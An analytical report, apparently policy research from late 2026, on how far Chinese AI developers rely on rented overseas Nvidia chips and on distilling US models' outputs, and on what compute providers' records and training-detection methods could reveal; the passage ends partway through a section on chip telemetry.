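# Monitoring cloud compute users and AI model customers to measure China's dependence on US inputs

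## The question and the background it needs

Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) have still kept releasing models only months behind the best American ones. Some observers take this as proof that the restrictions fail, while others suspect that the Chinese companies still depend on American inputs that outsiders do not see, mainly American chips rented abroad and the answers of American models. The firms that rent out the chips and sell access to the models keep customer records, which might help settle the question if someone could collect and trust them.

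In October 2026, Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, suggested that China's progress in AI could weaken the effect of the chip restrictions. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports his finding that the best Chinese model trailed the American leader by 3 percent on LiveBench, a public test, down from 15 percent earlier in the year and 9 percent in May. He credited growing expertise in China and researchers' skill at fitting models to the hardware they can get.

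The House Select Committee on the CCP, which examines US competition with the Chinese Communist Party, draws the opposite conclusion from the same progress. It argues that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without imported chipmaking equipment and memory, restricted US chips accessed through foreign clouds, and capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, wrote in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that Chinese developers had trained on Claude's answers without permission. It argued that anyone unaware of this would mistake their advances for proof that innovation can get around export controls, when the advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

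Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it has long supported the controls that the argument defends. Its post counts exchanges and accounts but does not measure what any Chinese model gained from them. Moonshot denies the charge, as it has every reason to do, and says the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from original changes to the architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Even Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which argues for sanctions on the Chinese laboratories, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given campaign adds to a model.

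### Training, renting and querying

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns its basic abilities from an enormous body of text, in long runs that take a great deal of computation. In post-training, the developer refines it for particular tasks, such as coding, by training it on worked examples or rewarding successful attempts. Running the finished model for users takes further computation. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training accounted for about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and is projected to reach 55 percent by late 2026.

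Compute means processing power. Engineers measure the total used in a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It estimates about eleven times as much, 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, but labels that figure speculative.

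A developer can do this work without owning the chips. It can contract with a compute provider, send its programs and data to the provider's data center, and receive the trained model back. This matters for export controls, which limit what a country's companies may sell abroad and to whom. The US rules for AI chips are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. For years they mostly applied to the physical chip, so a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted Nvidia processor could rent the same processor in Malaysia without importing anything. BIS set out to narrow this gap with a rule in force since 19 November 2026.

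Access to a closed American model works in a similar way. The model stays on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, and customers send requests and receive answers through an API, an interface between their software and the model. A customer who keeps the answers can use them to train another model. This is called distillation, and the two models are called the teacher and the student. The student's developer may train it to copy the teacher's good answers, have the teacher write practice tasks, or have the teacher grade the student's attempts. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is unauthorized when the teacher's developer forbids it in its terms of service, as Anthropic does for the companies it accuses of distilling its models.

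Many Chinese developers instead publish their models' weights, the numbers a model has learned. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer has no comparable way to see who uses it.

### How close Chinese models are

Evaluators usually measure the gap in time. They take a new model's score and estimate how long ago the most capable American models reached the same level. Several of the best-known estimates come from comparing open-weight models with closed ones, which is a reasonable proxy because the strongest open-weight models of 2026 came mostly from China. This comparison leaves out the models that Chinese companies keep closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max.

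The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier on this index by an average of four months, or eight points, since January. Eight points also separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so a lag in months does not correspond to a fixed gap in capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, puts the general lag at about three months in October 2025. For cyber capabilities alone, it puts the lag at six to seven months in October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

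The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made a similar comparison in mid-2026, limited to hacking skills. On 70 short tasks in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of June 2026 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks against computer networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute had found lags of six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025, so the gap on its tests had narrowed. It warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results.

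The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, runs the evaluations for the American government. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on cyber tasks, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and placed it about eight months behind. Its method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting this formula to all the results puts every model on one scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than twelve times as high.

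The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a lag of only about two months. Much of the difference between the estimates comes from which tests are counted. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, the scores were 44 and 78. Developers can train toward public questions, deliberately or not. And when every strong model scores above 90 percent, a real difference in ability shows up as only a few points. Lea's 3 percent figure from LiveBench therefore cannot represent the overall gap.

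CAISI found the same pattern with GLM-5.2. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test and matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, overall. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares trends on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private testers often access open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the original.

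Newer models have changed this picture somewhat but have not overturned it. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis in July 2026, but fell to ninth by September as American companies released new models. Its cyber results were much weaker than its July ranking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and CAISI, found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that by late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. Artificial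 Analysis had changed its method in the meantime, so part of that gap may come from the new tests.

The 2026 measurements best fit a lag of four to eight months in Chinese models' general capability, and the higher figure deserves somewhat more weight because it draws on private tests. Qian argues that claims of China catching up go beyond what the evaluations support, since they have shown Chinese models months behind throughout the past year. This lag weakens the case that the controls are failing, but it does not establish hidden reliance on US inputs.

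Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Kimi K2.5 used roughly an eleventh of the training compute. Moonshot also had almost six more months to learn from published methods. Better engineering could explain the result, and so could training on American models' answers, but the scores and compute totals aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

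### What a developer draws on, and who could see it

| Input | How a Chinese developer obtains it | Could customer monitoring reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | From Huawei and other Chinese designers | No |
| Imported or smuggled chips | By licensed purchase, or through disguised shipments | No; this is a matter for sales and customs records |
| Rented compute | From data centers outside China | **Yes**, through the compute provider |
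| Outputs of US models | Through an API, directly or from a reseller | **Yes**, through the model's developer or the cloud that hosts it |
| Published research | From papers, code and open-weight models | No |

Customer monitoring therefore can't measure three of the five inputs, and those three are substantial. For example, the House committee cites reports that leading Chinese companies could receive more than 400,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips under American licenses. If a developer trained a model on such chips in China, records of cloud rentals and model queries would not cover that training.

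For the other two, much depends on what a provider knows about its customer. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, familiar from banking, require a business to verify who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. But the customer of record, who signs the contract and pays, may not be the end user, who trains the model or uses its answers. A company in Singapore might lease a cluster of chips and hand all of it over to engineers in Beijing, or a reseller might open thousands of API accounts and sell access to them. In either case, a provider that checked only the customer of record could have accurate records and still not know who the end user was.

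### Use and dependence

Even if the provider identified the end user, its records would show only use, such as how many chips a customer rented and for how long, or how many requests it sent to a model. They would not measure dependence, which is how much later or weaker Chinese frontier models would be if a given US input were withdrawn and developers had adapted. A company might rent every chip it trains on and still depend little on renting, because it could get similar capacity at home for somewhat more money. Another might buy only a modest number of answers from an American model but have no substitute for them.

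Moonshot is the clearest example of such a counterfactual. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters, in a story carried by The Business Times in November 2026, that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas compute. The person said capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall. This is one anonymous account of an internal forecast, and Moonshot had barely begun to adapt. It was seeking more compute in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. The lasting effect could be smaller than the initial delay, or larger if European providers also cut off access.

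Losing an input may also change what a company builds. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but delayed it. One of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to better American safeguards against distillation. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. The company says GLM-5.4 matches models three or four times that size. If that is true, measuring Z.ai's loss by the length of the GLM-5.5 delay would overstate it.

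There is also no single figure for China's dependence. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, while other developers combine Nvidia and domestic hardware. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected measures against distillation to have an effect sooner, because they affect the post-training behind intermediate releases. He expected limits on rented compute to affect the large pretraining runs for flagship models. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. If so, a developer that loses its rented compute also gets less out of the answers it has collected from American models, and separate estimates of dependence on the two inputs cannot simply be added together.

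### What makes a check enforceable

Most of what the public knows about these customers comes from companies that chose to publish it. Anthropic decided which campaigns to describe in its February post and in how much detail, and readers cannot check its attributions against the underlying logs. A company that found nothing, or did not look, did not have to say so. Developers can also close the accounts of customers who break their terms of service, but Just Security notes that new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours.

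An enforceable check needs a legal duty to identify customers and keep records, a penalty for providers that neglect it, and a way for an authority to find out whether they have. A compute provider earns money from the customers it might have to turn away, so its signed statement that it has asked the right questions is weak evidence unless someone can compare it with contracts, payments and actual use.

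## How Chinese developers use American chips they do not own

A rented Nvidia chip usually passes through several companies before a Chinese developer uses it. Nvidia sells the chip to a server maker. A cloud operator buys the finished server and installs it in a data center, which may belong to another company. The operator then sells computing time to the developer, or to a reseller or overseas subsidiary that signs the contract in the developer's place. Each company knows its own supplier and customer but may know little about the others in the chain.

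### A short chain: INF Tech

In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal traced one such chain from California to Jakarta. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarizes the investigation. Nvidia sold Blackwell chips, then its most advanced, to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 chips each, 2,304 in total, to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million. Indosat's customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health.

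Aivres knew who Indosat's customer would be when it sold the servers, because it had found INF Tech for Indosat before the purchase. Representatives of Fudan University, where INF Tech's founder heads the AI institute, joined the negotiations, but only INF Tech signed. Indosat therefore knew its customer of record, but could not tell from the signature alone whether university researchers would also use the chips. Nvidia said its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received the chips, but that check covers the buyers and not necessarily the people who rent from them.

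PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* adds that Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US trade blacklist since 2023, owns a third of Aivres' parent company, and that the servers went to China. The other accounts place them in Jakarta. The location matters because shipping the servers to China would have required a US license.

Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, considers 2,300 chips enough to refine a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. This seems to underrate them. Nvidia rates each chip at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. If a developer achieves 40 percent of that speed, the whole cluster performs

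2,304 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

At this rate, the 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5 would take about 29 days. GPT-5's estimated total would take about eleven months. The calculation leaves out experiments and failed runs, which can add a great deal of compute, so building Kimi K2.5 would have taken INF Tech longer than a month. Still, a cluster that is small by American standards is large enough to matter for a Chinese frontier model.

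### A long chain: Megaspeed and Alibaba

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought and rented out chips on a much larger scale. Reuters reviewed 110 of its internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered servers from Aivres. Megaspeed also agreed to lease space from data center owners, including 96 megawatts from YTL DC South for $897 million over seven years. Its Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries had agreements with each other for about $300 million in cloud services. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that belongs to Alibaba, appears most often as a customer.

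A data center owner in this chain deals with Megaspeed and need not know who rents the servers. Megaspeed deals with Apex, whose name does not reveal its Chinese parent. Alibaba sells cloud services to others, so it may not be the end user either. *How Nvidia chips came within reach of Chinese military despite restrictions*, a New York Times investigation by Mozur and Satariano, reports that Alibaba co-founded Zhejiang Lab, a research institute with military ties. The reporters could not determine whether computing power from Megaspeed ever reached the lab. Alibaba says it provides no services to the military.

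The Reuters records total $13.3 billion, but this includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. Mozur and Satariano put Megaspeed's actual purchases of Nvidia chips at more than $4 billion. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed in Báo Mới's *Gần 12 tỷ USD đơn hàng chip Nvidia*, counted nearly $12 billion in orders.

Some of Speedmatrix's orders match agreements with Apex. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips for $547 million, and one Apex agreement covers exactly 2,248 computing modules. Speedmatrix also ordered 249 modules of the newer GB300 type for $804 million, and another Apex agreement adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). A rack of 72 GB300 chips is rated at 180 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, so 249 racks would supply exactly 44,820. Megaspeed very probably bought these machines for Alibaba's subsidiary.

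Apex may also have financed them. One entry records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 modules, or about $3.4 million each, slightly more than the $3.2 million Megaspeed agreed to pay for each GB300 module. Mozur and Satariano's sources likewise describe Alibaba as Megaspeed's financial backer. A customer that pays the full price of a machine in advance and then uses it for years is hard to distinguish from an owner. This matters legally because the US introduced rules in 2023 against shipping restricted chips that others acquire on behalf of Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

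Internal approvals are stronger evidence than anonymous recollections, but they record what Megaspeed agreed to, not what it delivered. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who used all the equipment or whether Megaspeed obtained any licenses it needed. The records do not show chips reaching China. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex on 23 November 2026 over the risk of diversion. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

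### ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, planned a similar arrangement in Malaysia. According to Realtid's *Nu får Kina tillgång till Nvidias toppteknik*, a Swedish account of another Wall Street Journal report, ByteDance was working with the operator Aolani Cloud to install about 36,000 Blackwell chips. The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion if the whole plan went ahead. At the time, Aolani said it was operating hardware worth about $100 million. ByteDance had also negotiated over more than 7,000 chips in Indonesia.

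The chips Tencent uses are in Japan and Australia, the Financial Times reported in December 2025. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300* gives the details. Datasection, a Japanese company that had recently moved from marketing into data centers, signed a $406 million contract and bought 5,000 B200 chips for a site near Osaka. An $800 million contract for Sydney followed, where the first 10,000 chips were newer B300s. Tan's figure of $1.2 billion for 15,000 B200 chips probably combines the two contracts. NowNaw, a Tokyo company, acts as intermediary. Datasection refers only to a "large customer", which the Financial Times' sources identified as Tencent.

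Neither account shows what the companies did with the chips. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, cites people with direct knowledge who told the Financial Times that both companies were training their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The move offshore began in April 2025, when Washington tightened controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. The sources said DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled enough Nvidia chips to keep training in China.

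Moonshot has reportedly used American chips and sought more. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had used such chips in Thailand. Buying the chips would have broken US rules, but renting them might not have. According to OODA Loop, three people told reporters that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwell models. Their account supports Kratsios's claim about the type of chip but doesn't establish how Moonshot got access to it.

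Moonshot then looked for capacity in Europe. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026) relays a CNBC report based on four unnamed people. One mentioned clusters of 8,000 chips or more. Two said Moonshot mainly wanted to run its finished model for users, while a third said it was also interested in training. No source reported a signed deal. One said Moonshot would have to pay 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, because operators and their lenders feared that Washington would ban such rentals.

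Nvidia seems to have seen the same risk. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had asked cloud companies to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers. Such a limit works only if the cloud companies know which customers are Chinese, including those that buy through a subsidiary or reseller.

### Why the rentals were legal

Export lawyers told The Wall Street Journal that INF Tech's arrangement complied with US rules, which generally did not cover remote use. According to Tan, BIS could have required foreign data centers to refuse Chinese customers as a condition of exporting chips to them, but it had not done so. It had even less authority over data centers inside the United States, because a sale to a company operating there is not an export. Osawa and Holmes, in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*, found that two American providers,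 Google and Microsoft, were also offering Chinese customers Nvidia servers outside China.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted such rentals, but the Trump administration dropped it before it took effect. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have let BIS treat remote access like an export, but the Senate did not vote on it. Rentals always faced some limits, however. *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*, another New York Times investigation, published in the Indian Express, notes that US law forbade companies anywhere from buying restricted American technology on behalf of a blacklisted company.

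Tan writes that Chinese customers had reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years, but does not say how many contracts this covers. Tencent's contract with Datasection was for five years, with an option for two more, while Apex's main agreement with Megaspeed ran only until March 2028. Many customers were therefore committed to foreign capacity well beyond November 2026, when the new US rule took effect. They could still lose access before their contracts ended, since Datasection, for example, could cancel if Washington changed the rules.

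### What the House committee concluded

The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded in 2026 that Chinese companies bypass chip controls by using clouds in third countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. It argued that these companies train their most advanced models there on American chips and use domestic chips largely for lower-end inference (running finished models). It recommended that Congress pass the Remote Access Security Act and direct BIS to require licenses for cloud access.

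Its evidence for this finding was thin. It relied on two examples from earlier reporting, Alibaba's training of its Qwen models in Southeast Asia and ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani. It described ByteDance as "deploying about 36,000" chips, although most were still only planned. It did not estimate how much Chinese training happens abroad. The examples do support the claim that large developers rent American chips for their most important models. The division of labor is less certain, because Moonshot reportedly wanted chips in Europe mainly for inference and DeepSeek trained in China.

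### How much of China's compute is rented

The table gives a rough count of rented chips, based on the named cases. It counts each of Apex's 615 modules as a rack of 72 chips, an assumption based on their price. It leaves out a second Apex entry for 440 systems, which may overlap with the first.

| Chinese company | Operator | Blackwell chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | 2,304 | Installed |
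| Tencent | Datasection, Japan and Australia | 15,000 | Osaka in use, Sydney planned |
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 | Mostly planned when reported |
| Alibaba | Megaspeed, Southeast Asia | 44,280 | Deposit recorded, delivery unconfirmed |

If the operators completed every plan, these add up to about 98,000 chips. Trade records allow a partial check of this total. The New York Times and the data firm ImportGenius found that Aivres shipped more than $3 billion of computers and equipment with Blackwell technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. At about $44,000 per chip, the price in both the Indosat and Megaspeed orders, this would be close to 70,000 chips. Some may have gone to non-Chinese customers, and other suppliers also served the region. A reasonable estimate is that Chinese developers were renting tens of thousands of Blackwell chips in early 2026,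 and 100,000 is possible.

Domestic production was not obviously larger. The House committee cites US officials' estimate that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. It also cites the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, whose figures imply that five of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips are equivalent to one Nvidia B300. By that ratio, Huawei's maximum output for 2025 equals about 40,000 B300s, not much more than ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers. It also counts some partly foreign-made chips as domestic, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced nearly three million components that a Chinese design firm passed on to Huawei.

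Estimates of legal imports depend on whether they count approvals or deliveries. The committee's figure of more than 400,000 H200 chips counts expected purchases. But by August, ByteDance and Tencent had received only 10,000 each, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). Beijing had reportedly been blocking H200 shipments at the border to protect its own chipmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

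Smuggling is even harder to measure, because the known cases are those that failed or left a trail. The largest American prosecution the committee lists involves $2.5 billion worth of servers, and the charges do not show how much got through undetected. The committee also cites reports that DeepSeek used "several thousand" smuggled Blackwell chips. US officials believe the whole trade is worth billions of dollars, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

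Nvidia's sales are a broader but less precise indicator. The company reported $12.4 billion in revenue from China for the six months to 26 July 2026, or 7 percent of its total. Culper Research estimated that more than 20 percent of the previous fiscal year's revenue was linked to China. Culper is a short seller that profits if Nvidia's share price falls, and its estimate covers a different period. The gap between the two percentages therefore doesn't measure the size of the rental market.

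These sources do not support a credible estimate of the rented share of China's compute. Neither the committee nor the investigations give a national total, and their figures mix chip counts with dollar amounts and plans with deliveries. Company budgets may not separate buying from renting either. Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* reports that Tencent has a budget covering both the purchase and rental of Nvidia hardware, and is considering moving up to half of it to domestic suppliers.

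### Why outsiders cannot identify the end user

Trade records can show who shipped a server, who imported it and what it cost. The New York Times used them to trace Aivres' servers to firms that serve Alibaba and ByteDance. But these records don't cover remote access, so they can't show who uses a server once it is in a data center.

Chips and their buyers can be hard to identify even when the hardware is shipped to China. Maginfra, a Chinese company near Inspur's headquarters, imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months. Over 1,500 of them were priced like advanced AI machines, but the records did not describe the chips inside. Bloomberg used the serial number of a GB300 rack in a Shanghai data center to identify its manufacturer, Gigabyte Technology of Taiwan, but Gigabyte declined to say who had bought the rack.

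Company accounts assign each sale to one place, which is a problem when several places are involved. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* reports that in November 2025 Nvidia switched from sorting revenue by customers' billing addresses to sorting it by the location of their headquarters. The change added $7.9 billion to the 2024 billings attributed to customers based in China. Nvidia warned that the headquarters, the end user and the shipping destination may all differ. In INF Tech's case, the server maker was in California, the machines were in Jakarta and the user was in Shanghai.

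Satellite images can show a data center's size and cooling equipment, which analysts can use to estimate its power consumption, but the images cannot show who rents the servers. Several customers may share a building full of Nvidia chips, and it looks the same from above whether they are Chinese or American.

Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on accounts from people who saw the work being arranged, that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the finished models home. Chip shipment records would not have shown this work.

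## What a compute provider can see and how it could identify the end user

A compute provider could help establish who a customer is, how much compute the customer uses and what the customer uses it for. Providers' existing records are most informative about how much compute a customer uses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of compute providers as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, drew on providers' privacy policies and six interviews with providers. It found that providers already collect most of the records in the table below because they need them for billing and maintenance.

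| Record | What it helps establish | Could a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, IP addresses | Identity | Yes, much of it |
| Chips rented and hours used | Amount of compute | Hardly |
| Power draw and network traffic | Amount and purpose | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity inside each chip | Amount and purpose | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and training settings | Purpose in detail | Providers normally cannot see these |

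### How much compute a customer uses

Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they know which chips a customer rented, how many and for how long. From this they can estimate the compute available for training, in the same way as for INF Tech's cluster:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of that speed the customer achieves in practice, which is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose a customer rents 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds. Each chip is rated at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilization, the total is

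4,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 5,184,000 ≈ 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is about 40 percent more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 and an eighth of its estimate for GPT-5.

Utilization is the least certain term, because it does not appear on the bill. At 30 percent the total falls to 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and at 50 percent it rises to 1.0 × 10²⁵. The number format also matters, because an H100 can work about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. A provider can narrow the range by measuring, for example, how many operations each chip performs or how much data it moves to and from memory.

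Even an exact total of the compute a customer used is only an upper limit on what went into any one model, because the customer may have divided the chips among several jobs. If the total is too small to train a given model, the developer must have done at least part of the training elsewhere, while a large enough total shows only that the developer could have trained it there.

A provider is unlikely to overlook a customer of this size. The example would cost about $29 million at the price of $5 per H100 hour assumed in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023). The paper says that customers who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, which often designed the cluster for them. The sales staff would therefore know that someone wanted thousands of chips, but might not know who would use them.

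### Training a model or running it

A provider can get a first indication of what a customer plans to do from its order. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the developer needs fast connections between all of them. To run a finished model, the developer can put separate copies on small groups of chips, even in different data centers. A customer that asks for 4,000 chips on one fast network is therefore probably planning to train a model, although it could also use the cluster to run models.

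The provider can also check network traffic. Heim and Egan expect a training cluster to have heavy internal traffic but few outside connections. A cluster that serves users sends a steady stream of answers to many internet addresses, and its traffic may dip at night. If Moonshot had rented a cluster in Europe, the operator could have told from the traffic whether Moonshot was training models there or only running them.

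Power draw also varies with the workload. In each step of a training run, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle of about one second that a meter on the whole facility could detect. The cycle's speed varies as chips overheat or connections become congested, so the method tracks the changing frequency instead of looking for a fixed one. Running models also makes power draw fluctuate, but not in a regular cycle.

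Two other groups tested their methods on real chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine standard readings from Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around a chip's power cables to record the current ten million times a second. All three groups also tried to disguise training as something else.

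| Study | Tested on | Main result | Hardest disguised cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center | At least 96% of training detected | At least 87% detected over a full day |

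Disguising training also makes it less efficient. In small-scale training, the disguise that worked best against Kimpson and colleagues' method required 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result. The strategies Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. A developer that rents chips because it is short of compute would lose much of what it gained by renting.

These accuracy figures can still mislead, because a provider may have far more other jobs than training runs. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other jobs. Suppose 50 of a provider's 1,000 jobs are training runs. The classifier would flag about 49 of them, but also about 29 of the other 950 jobs, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. *Governing Through the Cloud* warned that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if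 each alarm means a report to the government. It suggested asking customers to declare what they are doing and using a classifier to choose which declarations to investigate.

None of the three groups tested its method on a real cluster of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari used machines with up to eight data center chips, and Kimpson and colleagues used synthetic data. Their meter also detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other jobs with a similar rhythm can set it off. But a large pretraining run needs an unusual cluster and produces unusual traffic, both of which the provider can see without a classifier, so it could probably recognize such a run if the developer didn't try to hide it.

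Post-training is harder to classify. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model generates many attempts at a task, which is the same kind of computation as answering users, and the developer then trains it on the results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation. If post-training takes up as much of Chinese developers' compute as SemiAnalysis projected for OpenAI and Anthropic, a monitor that recognizes only pretraining will miss a large part of their work on rented chips.

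### What encryption hides

A customer can encrypt its stored data and its network traffic. The provider then cannot read the contents, but it can still see how much data moves, when, and between which addresses. Confidential computing also protects data while the chip processes it. The chip keeps code and data in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the provider's software cannot read. Nvidia's H100 has this feature.

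The provider still knows how many chips the customer has and for how long, and an outside meter can still measure how much power the chips draw. But the provider cannot tell which model the customer is training or whether the training data include answers from an American model. In principle, the customer could also use confidential computing to prove one fact, such as which dataset it used, without revealing anything else. *Governing Through the Cloud* noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated such proofs in commercial use.

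### Readings from the chip and checks on its location

A chip's telemetry, the readings it reports about itself, is only as trustworthy as whoever collects it. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish between a cloud customer trying to fool the provider and a provider trying to fool a regulator. The customer controls its own programs but not the underlying machine, so the provider can trust the readings. A dishonest provider, however, could give the regulator invented readings or replay old ones from harmless work.

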